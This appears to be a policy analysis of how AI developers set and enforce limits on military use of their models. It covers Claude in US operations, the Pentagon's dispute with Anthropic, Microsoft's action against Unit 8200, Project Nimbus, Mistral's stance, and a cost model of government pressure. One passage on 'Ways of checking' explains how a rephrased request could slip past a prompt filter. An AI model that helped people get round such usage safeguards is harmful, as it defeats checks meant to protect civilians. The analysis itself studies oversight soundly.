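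Albergotti reported that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials who were monitoring the raid. He thought it had played "no meaningful role" in seizing Maduro, because the technology was not yet good enough. This judgment was an informed guess, based on what people at Palantir had told him about how the company generally uses language models.

Officials have come close to confirming that the military used Claude in the Maduro raid. In the memo that justified the supply chain risk designation, Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations, but he did not name the operation. He discussed the raid on a podcast in March and said he had worried that the software might go down or refuse a request in "the next fight like this one", as Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa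 moment’ when defense leaders realized how* (2026). That worry makes most sense if the military had relied on Claude in the raid.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the raid broke either of the two limits. Anthropic's terms contained other restrictions at the time, and a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied with its policy in every case. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company worked closely with its partners "to ensure compliance". Anthropic could not directly see what the military did with Claude, so its confidence must have rested largely on what the Pentagon and Palantir told it.

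### The air campaign against Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed his forces were using AI tools to sift through data. According to DefenseScoop, he said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" and did not name any particular system.

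The evidence about Claude is mostly unofficial. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). "Target identification" could mean anything from spotting a radar in a photograph to listing buildings to bomb. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used in the* (2026) gave more detail, reporting that Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them.

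Michael later confirmed that Claude had been part of the platform when he told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". He did not say which strikes Claude had contributed to.

American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The first day averages one target every 86 seconds. This does not show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many officers work at the same time and armed forces prepare target lists in advance. But the pace makes Cooper's assurance harder to interpret. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp" if targeting went fast enough. Anthropic's limit requires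 a human decision on each attack, but as far as is publicly known, it sets no minimum time for that decision.

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. By June the Pentagon was investigating the strike but had not publicly claimed responsibility.

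That month, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision" and he thought the military had followed it.

The Next Web correctly objected that Amodei could not know that the military had obeyed the principle without knowing how it had used Claude. He may have been relying on assurances like Cooper's, which are some evidence, but they came from the people whose conduct was in question.

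It is not known whether Claude was involved in the strike on the school. If it was, and an officer approved the strike in the mistaken belief that the building was military, nobody would have broken Anthropic's limit, because a human would have made the decision. Even a perfect compliance check would not have shown Amodei whether Claude had helped choose the target.

### How long Claude stayed in military systems

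On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told every office to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September, to carry out the six-month phase-out Trump had ordered. Some civilian agencies moved much faster, and the Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. The military was at war and had Claude built into its software. Before the ban, Anthropic had promised to keep its models available "for as long as required" if the Pentagon chose to switch suppliers.

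The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, may have started using a new Anthropic model during the phase-out. Lin cited news reports from around April that the agency had begun deploying Mythos, the model officials wanted for cyber defence.

Vincent reported that on 10 September Michael said "about 90%" of classified work had moved to other suppliers and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. The removal had therefore already overrun the 180 days. It is unclear what he was counting, and 90% of systems could be a very different amount from 90% of daily use. In October the Pentagon said that its use of Claude had ended, but BBC sources contradicted this.

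Anthropic could not settle that disagreement, because it cannot reach an installed copy of Claude. The company might notice that payments had stopped, but it would not see a copy that somebody had forgotten to remove or decided to keep.

### Ways of checking

OpenAI relies partly on its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers to address this problem. An engineer at a military headquarters would probably notice if officers wanted to connect a model to a drone's firing controls, because they would need technical help. The engineer could miss officers pasting a list of phone locations into a chat window, which requires no help, and would see only a few offices of a very large department. Secrecy rules could also prevent the engineer from describing a problem to colleagues without clearance, perhaps including the executives who would decide whether to object.

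Filters can examine every prompt, including those no engineer sees. They work best when a request's purpose is plain, as when someone asks for the names of everybody at a protest in Portland. But an analyst could get much the same result by asking which of 5,000 numbered devices were near certain coordinates on a certain evening, and the filter might not detect that the devices belonged to Americans. It also could not detect whether an officer reviewed a list of targets after the model produced it.

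A filter helps a developer check compliance only if the developer receives the results. Anthropic does not receive Claude Gov's risk scores, so it cannot use them for this purpose. OpenAI's published clauses do not specify who would read an alert from its filters on a classified network or what would happen next.

An audit could go further, because an auditor could look at what people did with the model's answers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that governments keep their own logs of which model they used, the prompts, any human interventions and the outcomes. The proposal is meant to make armed forces less dependent on suppliers, and it would also put the filters and rules under government control. The developer would lose influence, but an inspector with access to the logs could check whether an officer had approved each target, and perhaps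 how long the approval took.

The inspector would miss anything done outside the logged system and could not tell from a log how carefully an officer had thought. The Pentagon is also unlikely to let a software company read the records of its strikes. An inspector general or another cleared body independent of the military command would be a more realistic inspector. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract might provide for something similar.

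Congress can ask broader questions than any developer can. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of selecting targets, which tools it used, and how it checked their accuracy. She also asked whether it used AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. Honest answers would show whether the Pentagon routinely ignored a limit, but they would not reveal one analyst's misuse unless the Pentagon had looked for it.

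Warren complained that the Pentagon had given no details of its contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, despite earlier requests from Congress. To show that its adoption of AI was going well, the Pentagon had reported that 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts. Those numbers measure how much employees use the tools, not what they use them for. A senator's letter can't force the department to answer, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena and hear classified evidence in closed session.

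### What an unchecked limit is worth

A written limit may differ little in practice from no limit if nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether it is followed. An officer who wants to break it risks trouble only from superiors, who may also want to break it. This weakens Anthropic's position as well as OpenAI's, because Anthropic asked for clearer prohibitions but had no better way to find out whether the military followed them.

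The limits probably still had some value. Military lawyers read contracts, and some officers will obey a rule just because it exists. The Pentagon also fought hard to remove two clauses that it could have signed and quietly ignored. Michael objected to them partly on principle, but he also seems to have expected them to bind the department.

Breaches can also come to light without a formal check. Outside investigators worked out what kind of missile had probably hit the school in Minab, and journalists learned from anonymous sources that the military had used Claude in Venezuela. If someone showed that a model had directed an attack without a human decision, a developer with a written limit on such use could say that the Pentagon had broken its promise. OpenAI says it could end its contract over such a violation. A developer that had agreed to any lawful use, with no further limit, could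 object but could not claim a breach, because it had agreed to allow that use.

Ending a contract would not remove a model that the military had already installed and could run on its own. A developer in Anthropic's position could withhold only the next version. Since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, it would also have to consider whether the Pentagon might exclude it as a supply chain risk for enforcing its limit. A developer could therefore decide not to object even when it had good grounds to.

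## Have developers dealing with other governments moved the same way?

If pressure from the US government explains why American developers loosened their rules, companies selling to other armed forces should have behaved differently. Some did, including Microsoft, which cut off part of the Israeli military in 2025 under its rule against mass surveillance. But Google and Amazon had signed away their right to do the same, and Mistral, a French developer, lets armed forces decide how to use its models.

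### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli army, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported on 6 August 2025 that the unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure, it could record almost everybody and decide later whose calls to play back.

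The intelligence sources gave different accounts of how the recordings were used. Three said the unit had used them to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the recordings.

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after staff and the public complained about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. The August allegations concerned Microsoft's own cloud, but Microsoft does not read customers' files in this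 kind of investigation because it has promised them privacy.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate without opening the files. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry.

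Microsoft never established what was in the recordings, and did not say outright that the unit had broken its terms. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was acceptable, which in effect put the burden of proof on the customer. This is one way around the problem Anthropic had on classified networks. A supplier that cannot read what a customer is doing may still act on circumstantial evidence, such as an implausibly large storage bill, but only if it runs the servers and can switch services off.

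### What made Microsoft act

Microsoft learned of the problem from the Guardian rather than through its own checks. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Leaked Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian also suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, were on Dutch servers by July. Some of that data may have belonged to other units.

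Microsoft was also under pressure from its staff and some of its investors. An engineer interrupted a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, in May, and in July 60 investors holding $80 million in shares, a tiny part of the company, asked for a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (The National, 2026) reports that protesters occupied Smith's office in late August and that in December shareholders rejected a proposal for an assessment of Microsoft's human rights checks. Protest alone had not been enough to make Microsoft act in May, when it cleared the ministry, but by September it had precise allegations that it could compare with its own records.

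European law may also have influenced Microsoft. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that courts might order cloud companies to restrict their services to Israel. It said that France and Germany required companies to look for human rights violations in their supply chains, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Microsoft therefore had a legal reason, apart from any principle, to enforce its rule on data stored in the Netherlands.

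Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew beforehand. In 2023 it expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. One intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the unit was storing, because they knew the unit had run out of space for audio files. Microsoft said the work was about cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians.

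Both accounts could be true of different people in the company. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that headquarters had investigated whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026, and several managers in its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft did not mention the departures in its final summary.

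### What the decision left in place

Microsoft still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation, and helps protect the country's networks. It disabled services for one unit, although dozens of Israeli army units had bought its cloud services.

The decision probably did not end the surveillance either. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about this. The military had earlier denied that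 Microsoft was storing or processing data for it, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records.

In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or conflict changes, and better guidance for staff. It will also reexamine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, and it has opened an anonymous channel for staff to report misuse. The channel may help most, because the information that mattered in 2025 came from people. None of the changes lets Microsoft see what a customer stores.

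Microsoft enforced its policies against a military customer in wartime and lost some business as a result. But the enforcement was late and narrow, and the customer could switch to another provider.

### The contract Google and Amazon signed

Israel had tried to prevent its other cloud suppliers from doing what Microsoft did. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. According to leaked documents described in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*, the companies are not allowed to suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials had feared that the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders. Both companies denied evading any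 legal obligations.

While Google was bidding for the Project Nimbus contract with Israel, a company lawyer told executives in a December 2020 email that Google would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", and that Israel could impose changes on its own. The Intercept published the email in *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). According to an Israeli overview of the contract, "adjusted" terms of service replace the companies' standard ones, and the government may make "any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue.

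In public, however, Google said that ministries using Nimbus had agreed to its normal terms and acceptable use policy. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff the same in October 2024. A Google spokesperson later said that nothing had changed, but would not discuss the wording about adjusted terms. Israel keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so they may contain some prohibitions. But Google has little means of enforcing them if it cannot suspend a customer who ignores them.

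Israel obtained in 2021 much of what Hegseth demanded in 2026. Its terms went further in one respect, because a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" can still object to an unlawful one and perhaps end the contract over it. When Google signed, its AI principles ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, and that promise stayed on its website until February 2025, when Google deleted its list of ruled-out uses. By then, it had already given up much of its power to enforce its rules with one large customer.

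The Israeli defence ministry has since rewarded the more compliant suppliers, Amazon and Google. Globes reported that the ministry's computing units had moved large parts of their cloud work to the two companies. It also reported that the ministry wanted a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one came up for renewal at the end of 2026, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software.

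### Mistral's ban and its exceptions

The version of Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) that took effect on 28 November 2025 prohibited content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, "such as weapons development, military and warfare". OpenAI had used nearly the same words until January 2024. The meaning of Mistral's clause is uncertain because it appears in a list of examples of illegal activity, and most of what an army does is legal.

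The ban mattered little to armies, because Mistral limited it to products on its own platform. The policy did not apply to models running on a customer's or partner's computers, or to Mistral's open models. A French officer might have broken the policy by drafting an infantry training plan with Mistral's public chatbot, but not by planning an attack with a Mistral model on the army's own servers.

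France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement in December 2025, a few weeks after that version of the policy took effect, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The agreement covers models, AI assistants and tools for processing documents. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) lists the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service among the bodies that may use them, along with the forces themselves. The armed forces chose to use their own servers, and the reporter Leo Marchandon quoted Mistral's promise that its products would run "on France's own infrastructure". Mistral revised its usage policy again in June 2026, too late for its military contracts to have depended on that revision.

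Mistral's defence work includes more than paperwork. In February 2025 it agreed to develop AI with Helsing (2025), a European defence company that makes strike drones used in Ukraine. They planned to focus on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into actions, such as a machine's movements. Mistral also has contracts with the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg and earns 10 to 15% of its revenue from defence, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026).

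Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told AFP in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He thought a defence ministry had far more legitimacy than a supplier to make those choices. Emil Michael had used much the same argument against Anthropic, but Mensch made it as a supplier, and there is no sign that anybody had threatened his company.

Mensch did accept one responsibility, choosing whom to work with. That is a real but blunt limit, because if Mistral objected to one thing a customer did, it could only tolerate it or stop supplying that customer altogether. Mensch may well believe what he says, but his position also helps Mistral's sales. Mistral offers governments "total sovereignty" over their weapons, and a supplier that reserved a say in how they were used could hardly promise that.

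### Open models

Mistral's exemption for open models is at least realistic, since Meta's ban did not stop Chinese researchers with military ties from building on Llama. A cloud company can do more to enforce the same rule. Microsoft's *Model Specific Terms* prohibit customers from using Llama for military purposes or espionage, or letting others do so, and Microsoft could close the account of a customer who broke them.

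### How far American pressure explains the pattern

The Trump administration's demands cannot be the whole explanation. Google and Amazon accepted Israel's terms about five years before Hegseth's memo, and Mistral was working with Helsing and the French forces before he wrote it. Mensch's position also somewhat supports the more favourable reading of the American changes, because it shows that a developer can decide without being forced that elected governments should make these decisions.

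The explanation still holds in a broader form, in which any government that buys enough can get the terms it wants. Israel wrote the Nimbus contract and told bidders that its terms were not negotiable. France is harder to classify, because nobody has published its agreement with Mistral, and a young company that markets itself on European sovereignty may not have needed persuading.

Microsoft looks like the exception, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. It ran the servers, its contract was a standard commercial one without Israel's special controls, and the money at stake was small for a company of its size. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but unlike Hegseth, it could not keep Microsoft out of the American military market. Eight months later, Microsoft joined the companies supplying the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". Microsoft has not shown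 that it would enforce the same rule against its own government, but calling this a double standard would be unfair without knowing the contract or having evidence that the Pentagon had misused Azure as Unit 8200 apparently did.

That would be the most informative test, particularly because Microsoft's rule is broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Smith said the company applies its ban on mass surveillance of civilians "in every country around the world", so it should protect people in Tehran as well as in Chicago. The existing cases differ in too many other ways to show what effect the customer had. Microsoft was enforcing an old rule on stored recordings, while OpenAI and Google were rewriting rules about what their models could be used for. Mistral, like the American developers, sells to its own government, so comparing it with them cannot show whether selling to one's own government affects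 a developer's policy. A developer with no military customers and no prospect of any would make a better control, but it would also have little reason to revisit its ban.

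## How strong were the pressures on developers?

The Pentagon's contracts were small by AI developers' standards, but the government could cause them much larger losses. Each of the four contracts of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. Eight months later, after the government had punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, the company's finance chief estimated that it could lose billions of dollars.

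### Contract money

Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, just before it signed its contract (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Six months of the contract at its maximum would have brought in $50 million, about 4% of that revenue. The same amount would have been 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion.

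OpenAI and Google had more revenue than Anthropic in 2025, so the contract made up a smaller share of it. The contract may have mattered more to xAI, which was younger and sold less.

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Their Pentagon contracts were worth at most $200 million a year combined, or about 0.2% of that revenue.

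None of this money was on offer when OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, or when Google deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025. If money influenced those decisions, it was money the companies hoped to make later. A first contract can lead to more, because the developer gets security clearances and officials get used to its product. Any estimate of how much the developers expected to earn this way is conjecture.

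Anthropic's court filings suggest that a military business can grow beyond one contract. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, chief financial officer Krishna Rao projected in March 2026 that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue from Defense Department work alone might be at risk. That is more than the contract could have paid in a year, so Rao must have been counting other sales too, presumably including those through contractors.

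Military and other government work was a small part of Anthropic's business. The company told prospective investors that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The figure may leave out revenue from contractors that buy Claude for government projects.

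### What the designation put at risk

Rao estimated that the government's actions together could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That would be at least $2 billion, which is twenty times the most the contract could pay in a year.

The estimate took into account how likely each customer was to adopt what Rao called a "maximal reading" of the government's orders. Because of Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, a company that made aircraft parts for the Air Force and also kitchen appliances might stop using Claude even for the appliances. Much of the feared loss depended on customers like this one responding to an order that the government later admitted no law had authorised.

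More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they feared being associated with it, according to the August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that regulates medicines. Anthropic also expected to lose between 50 and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if all the measures stayed in force.

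Contractors had practical reasons for caution even without Hegseth's wider ban. The 2018 law behind one of the two designations is applied through standard contract clauses, which cover anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance" of the affected work, so a company might have to find out which of its programmers had used Claude, and for which product. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four associations wrote that contracts had ended, partnerships had frozen, and members had spent weeks working out what officials' social media posts required. The associations wanted the court to overturn the designation, so they had reason to stress the damage, but the confusion they described is easy to believe.

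Civilian agencies also cut Anthropic off quickly. In August 2025 the company had announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. Within about a week of Trump's order, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security had called for firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access to Claude, and State Department staff had been told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". These sales were small in 2026, but Anthropic also lost the chance to expand them.

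It is much less clear how much revenue Anthropic lost. Rao was forecasting what would happen if all the measures stood, and a judge blocked most of them on 26 March. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A week later, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quoted the company's prospectus, the document investors receive before a public share sale, in which Anthropic wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses". A company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is probably the safer account of what Anthropic could demonstrate.

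Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, though it might have grown faster without the designation. If revenue in the second half of 2026 only matches the first, a loss of $2 billion would be about 6% of the year's total. That would hurt Anthropic but hardly destroy it, whereas the same measures could put a young company that sold mainly to defence contractors out of business.

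### Goodwill in Washington

A developer may also worry about government decisions unrelated to the Pentagon. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $630 million a week in the first half of the year. Customers could presumably still use its older models, but losing access to the newest ones for a few weeks might cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon contract could pay in a year.

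The restrictions and their effect are documented, but a link to the quarrel with the Pentagon is conjecture. Anthropic listed both episodes among the government actions that could hurt its business, but it had reason to warn investors about each whether or not they were connected. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety. Many of the dangers that companies list in a prospectus never come about.

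In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump and had supported regulating AI. He was angry when he wrote it, and was addressing staff who had just seen the government cut off their company. But if other developers' executives believed the same, they had a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, whether or not he was right.

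Developers may plausibly have had similar fears about chips and energy, but there is less evidence for this. They need permits and electricity for data centres, and the federal government decides who may buy advanced chips abroad. An executive planning a data centre might well prefer not to anger the administration over two clauses in a military contract. None of the developers that accepted "any lawful use" has given such fears as a reason, though a company would be unlikely to admit to them.

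SpaceX, which now includes xAI, has the most obvious reason to avoid a dispute with the government. As it prepared to go public, it told investors that strong relationships with American government agencies were critical to its business, and that any deterioration in them could materially harm the company. A dispute over a chatbot could endanger its much larger government business. This may help explain why xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand so readily, though xAI may simply have had no objection to the term.

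The June restrictions might also have frightened Anthropic's competitors. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. This comment is speculation and concerns model releases rather than military terms, but it shows how punishing one company could change what another expects.

### A worked example

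Suppose that a developer gains *b* from a government contract, bears a cost *c* if it drops a limit to get the contract, and suffers a penalty *p* if it refuses. The cost *c* includes the staff and customers who would leave, and also how much the developer's leaders would mind the use itself. The developer gives way when

*b* + *p* > *c*.

Suppose the contract is worth $100 million to the developer, and dropping the limit would cost it the equivalent of $300 million. If there is no penalty for refusing, the developer refuses. To change its mind with money alone, the government would have to offer more than three times as much.

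Now suppose the developer sees a 20% chance that refusing will cost it $2 billion in lost business. The expected penalty is $400 million. Adding the $100 million contract brings the total to $500 million, which is more than *c*, so the developer gives way. It would give way even if the contract paid nothing, because the expected penalty alone is greater than *c*. With the contract worth $100 million, the developer gives way if it sees more than a 10% chance of punishment.

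The figures are invented, apart from the contract's yearly ceiling, and the $2 billion is only the low end of Rao's estimate. But the example shows why a contract's share of revenue is a poor measure of the pressure on a developer. A buyer that pays very little can still have great influence over the developer if it can damage the rest of the business.

The government's threat can also work without anyone being punished, as long as developers think punishment is likely enough. For the next developer, *p* falls if a court quickly blocks a penalty and rises if a court upholds one.

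Anthropic refused even after Hegseth told it that he would prevent it from partnering with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or with any other agency. On this model, either its *c* was very large or it did not expect the threat to succeed, or both. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and it may also have expected a judge to find the measures illegal.

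An obvious weakness of the model is that it puts a number on everything. Some people would refuse any sum to help with a use they think is wrong, so no value of *c* is useful for them. Executives also don't know *p* when they decide. They may overestimate it after seeing what happened to Anthropic, or dismiss it because the government still wants their product.

### When one willing supplier is enough

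A developer's refusal prevents a use only if the buyer cannot get what it needs elsewhere. Suppose four developers have equally good models, and each could gain $100 million from the contract. They differ only in how much they would mind dropping a limit. The last column shows the same expected penalty as before, $400 million.

| Developer | Cost of dropping the limit ($ million) | No penalty | With the penalty |
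|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | 200 | Refuses | Accepts |
| C | 450 | Refuses | Accepts |
| D | 3,000 | Refuses | Refuses |

If there is no penalty for refusing, three of the four developers refuse, but the government buys from A and gets everything it wanted. If the government had previously divided its work equally among the four, A's share rises from a quarter to all of it. Limits disappear from the government's contracts, although no developer has changed its mind, because the government has stopped using the developers that keep them.

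A buyer is more likely to find a developer that accepts its terms when it has more suppliers to ask. If each developer independently had an 80% chance of refusing, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of four would accept, and an 83% chance with eight. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but having more suppliers will still usually help the buyer.

One developer's acceptance can also change what the others do. C's cost of accepting might consist of $370 million for the harm it thinks its refusal would prevent and $80 million for damage to its reputation. Once A has agreed to supply the government, C may conclude that its own refusal would no longer prevent any harm. Its cost then falls to $80 million, which is less than the contract is worth, so C accepts without any threat, even though it still thinks the use is harmful.

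This reasoning often underestimates what a refusal can achieve. The replacement may be less capable or take longer to install, so the refusal still prevents or delays some harm. If B, C and D all keep their limits, the government depends on A alone, which gives A more power to ask for limits. But if each developer gives in because it expects the others to, that expectation can come true and make refusing alone pointless.

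The Pentagon's situation in 2026 was between these cases. In February it had no other leading model on its classified networks, but by September it had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers.

Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon and forced it into an expensive switch of suppliers, but probably did not prevent any particular use for long. Its indirect effect may have been larger. OpenAI's first contract might have attracted far less attention if Anthropic had not just refused a similar deal, and OpenAI strengthened its language on surveillance within days.

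If one willing supplier is enough, it is less obvious why the government would punish the others. One possible reason is that the Pentagon wanted the best models, and officials admitted that Anthropic's competitors were slightly behind for some work. Another is that a buyer with several compliant suppliers can bargain over price and does not depend on any one of them. Punishing D in the table would not change D's decision, but it might persuade B and C to comply, because they have more ordinary reasons to fear punishment.

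Punishment could also drive suppliers away. TechNet and the other associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. The companies that care most about their usage limits would be the most likely to leave, so a larger share of the remaining suppliers would accept the Pentagon's terms.

### Pressure from staff

Employees have pushed in the other direction, with mixed results. Google gave up Project Maven after a staff letter in 2018, but it went ahead with its classified Pentagon deal in 2026 despite another letter. The second letter had less than a fifth as many signatures, even though Google had grown considerably since 2018.

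The smaller number doesn't necessarily mean that the others approved. Some may have feared for their jobs, and some of the strongest opponents had already resigned. Staff at OpenAI have resigned too. Resignations put pressure on a company because skilled researchers are hard to replace, but they also remove critics. After several rounds of resignations, the remaining staff will tend to object less, and management will find it easier to sign the next military contract.

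Staff at competing companies also supported Anthropic in court. In the California case, Judge Lin cited a brief from 38 employees of major AI companies. They warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how the technology might go catastrophically wrong. But they were objecting to the punishment of Anthropic, so an engineer could sign the brief and still think that OpenAI or Google was right to accept the Pentagon's terms.

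A company could oppose the government's penalty against Anthropic and still work with the Pentagon. On 10 March, Microsoft asked the California court to accept a brief supporting Anthropic's request for an emergency order against the government (Microsoft, 2026). Less than two months later, it made its own classified agreement with the Pentagon. Microsoft had a selfish reason to object to the penalty, since it could be the next supplier to face one.

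Critics' clearest success was OpenAI's amendment of 2 March, three days after it made its deal. OpenAI's employees, users and outside lawyers all complained at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell whose complaints mattered most. Their influence had limits, since the amendment did not cover autonomous weapons.

### Users and investors

Some users moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026, after OpenAI took the deal that Anthropic had refused. The pressure this put on OpenAI depended on how many of them were paying and how long they stayed away. At $20 a month, a common price for a chatbot subscription, OpenAI would have to lose about 417,000 subscribers for a full year, or five million for one month, to cancel out $100 million of contract revenue.

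Many of the people who installed Claude may also have kept ChatGPT, and OpenAI lost little revenue when users of the free version left. But a developer loses more than subscription fees if its users come to distrust it, because they may recommend a competitor at work, where one decision can move thousands of accounts.

The companies' overall results do not show how much users cared. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* mentioned reports that OpenAI had missed some of its internal targets for revenue and users, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described a "vertical wall of demand" for its products. OpenAI could have missed those targets for many reasons, including better competing products. Anthropic's growth is just as hard to interpret, because companies that buy Claude to write software may have no opinion about military drones.

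Some investors contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and Rao told the court that the damage could be "almost impossible to reverse". Yet by the time Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, with the legal dispute still going on, investors valued it above OpenAI. They may have expected it to win in court, or thought its growth mattered far more than its military sales.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might still discount Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The dispute with the Pentagon could remind them of that duty. This was speculation about a future share price, and the dispute could instead raise the price, since some customers may prefer a supplier that has shown it will keep an unpopular promise.

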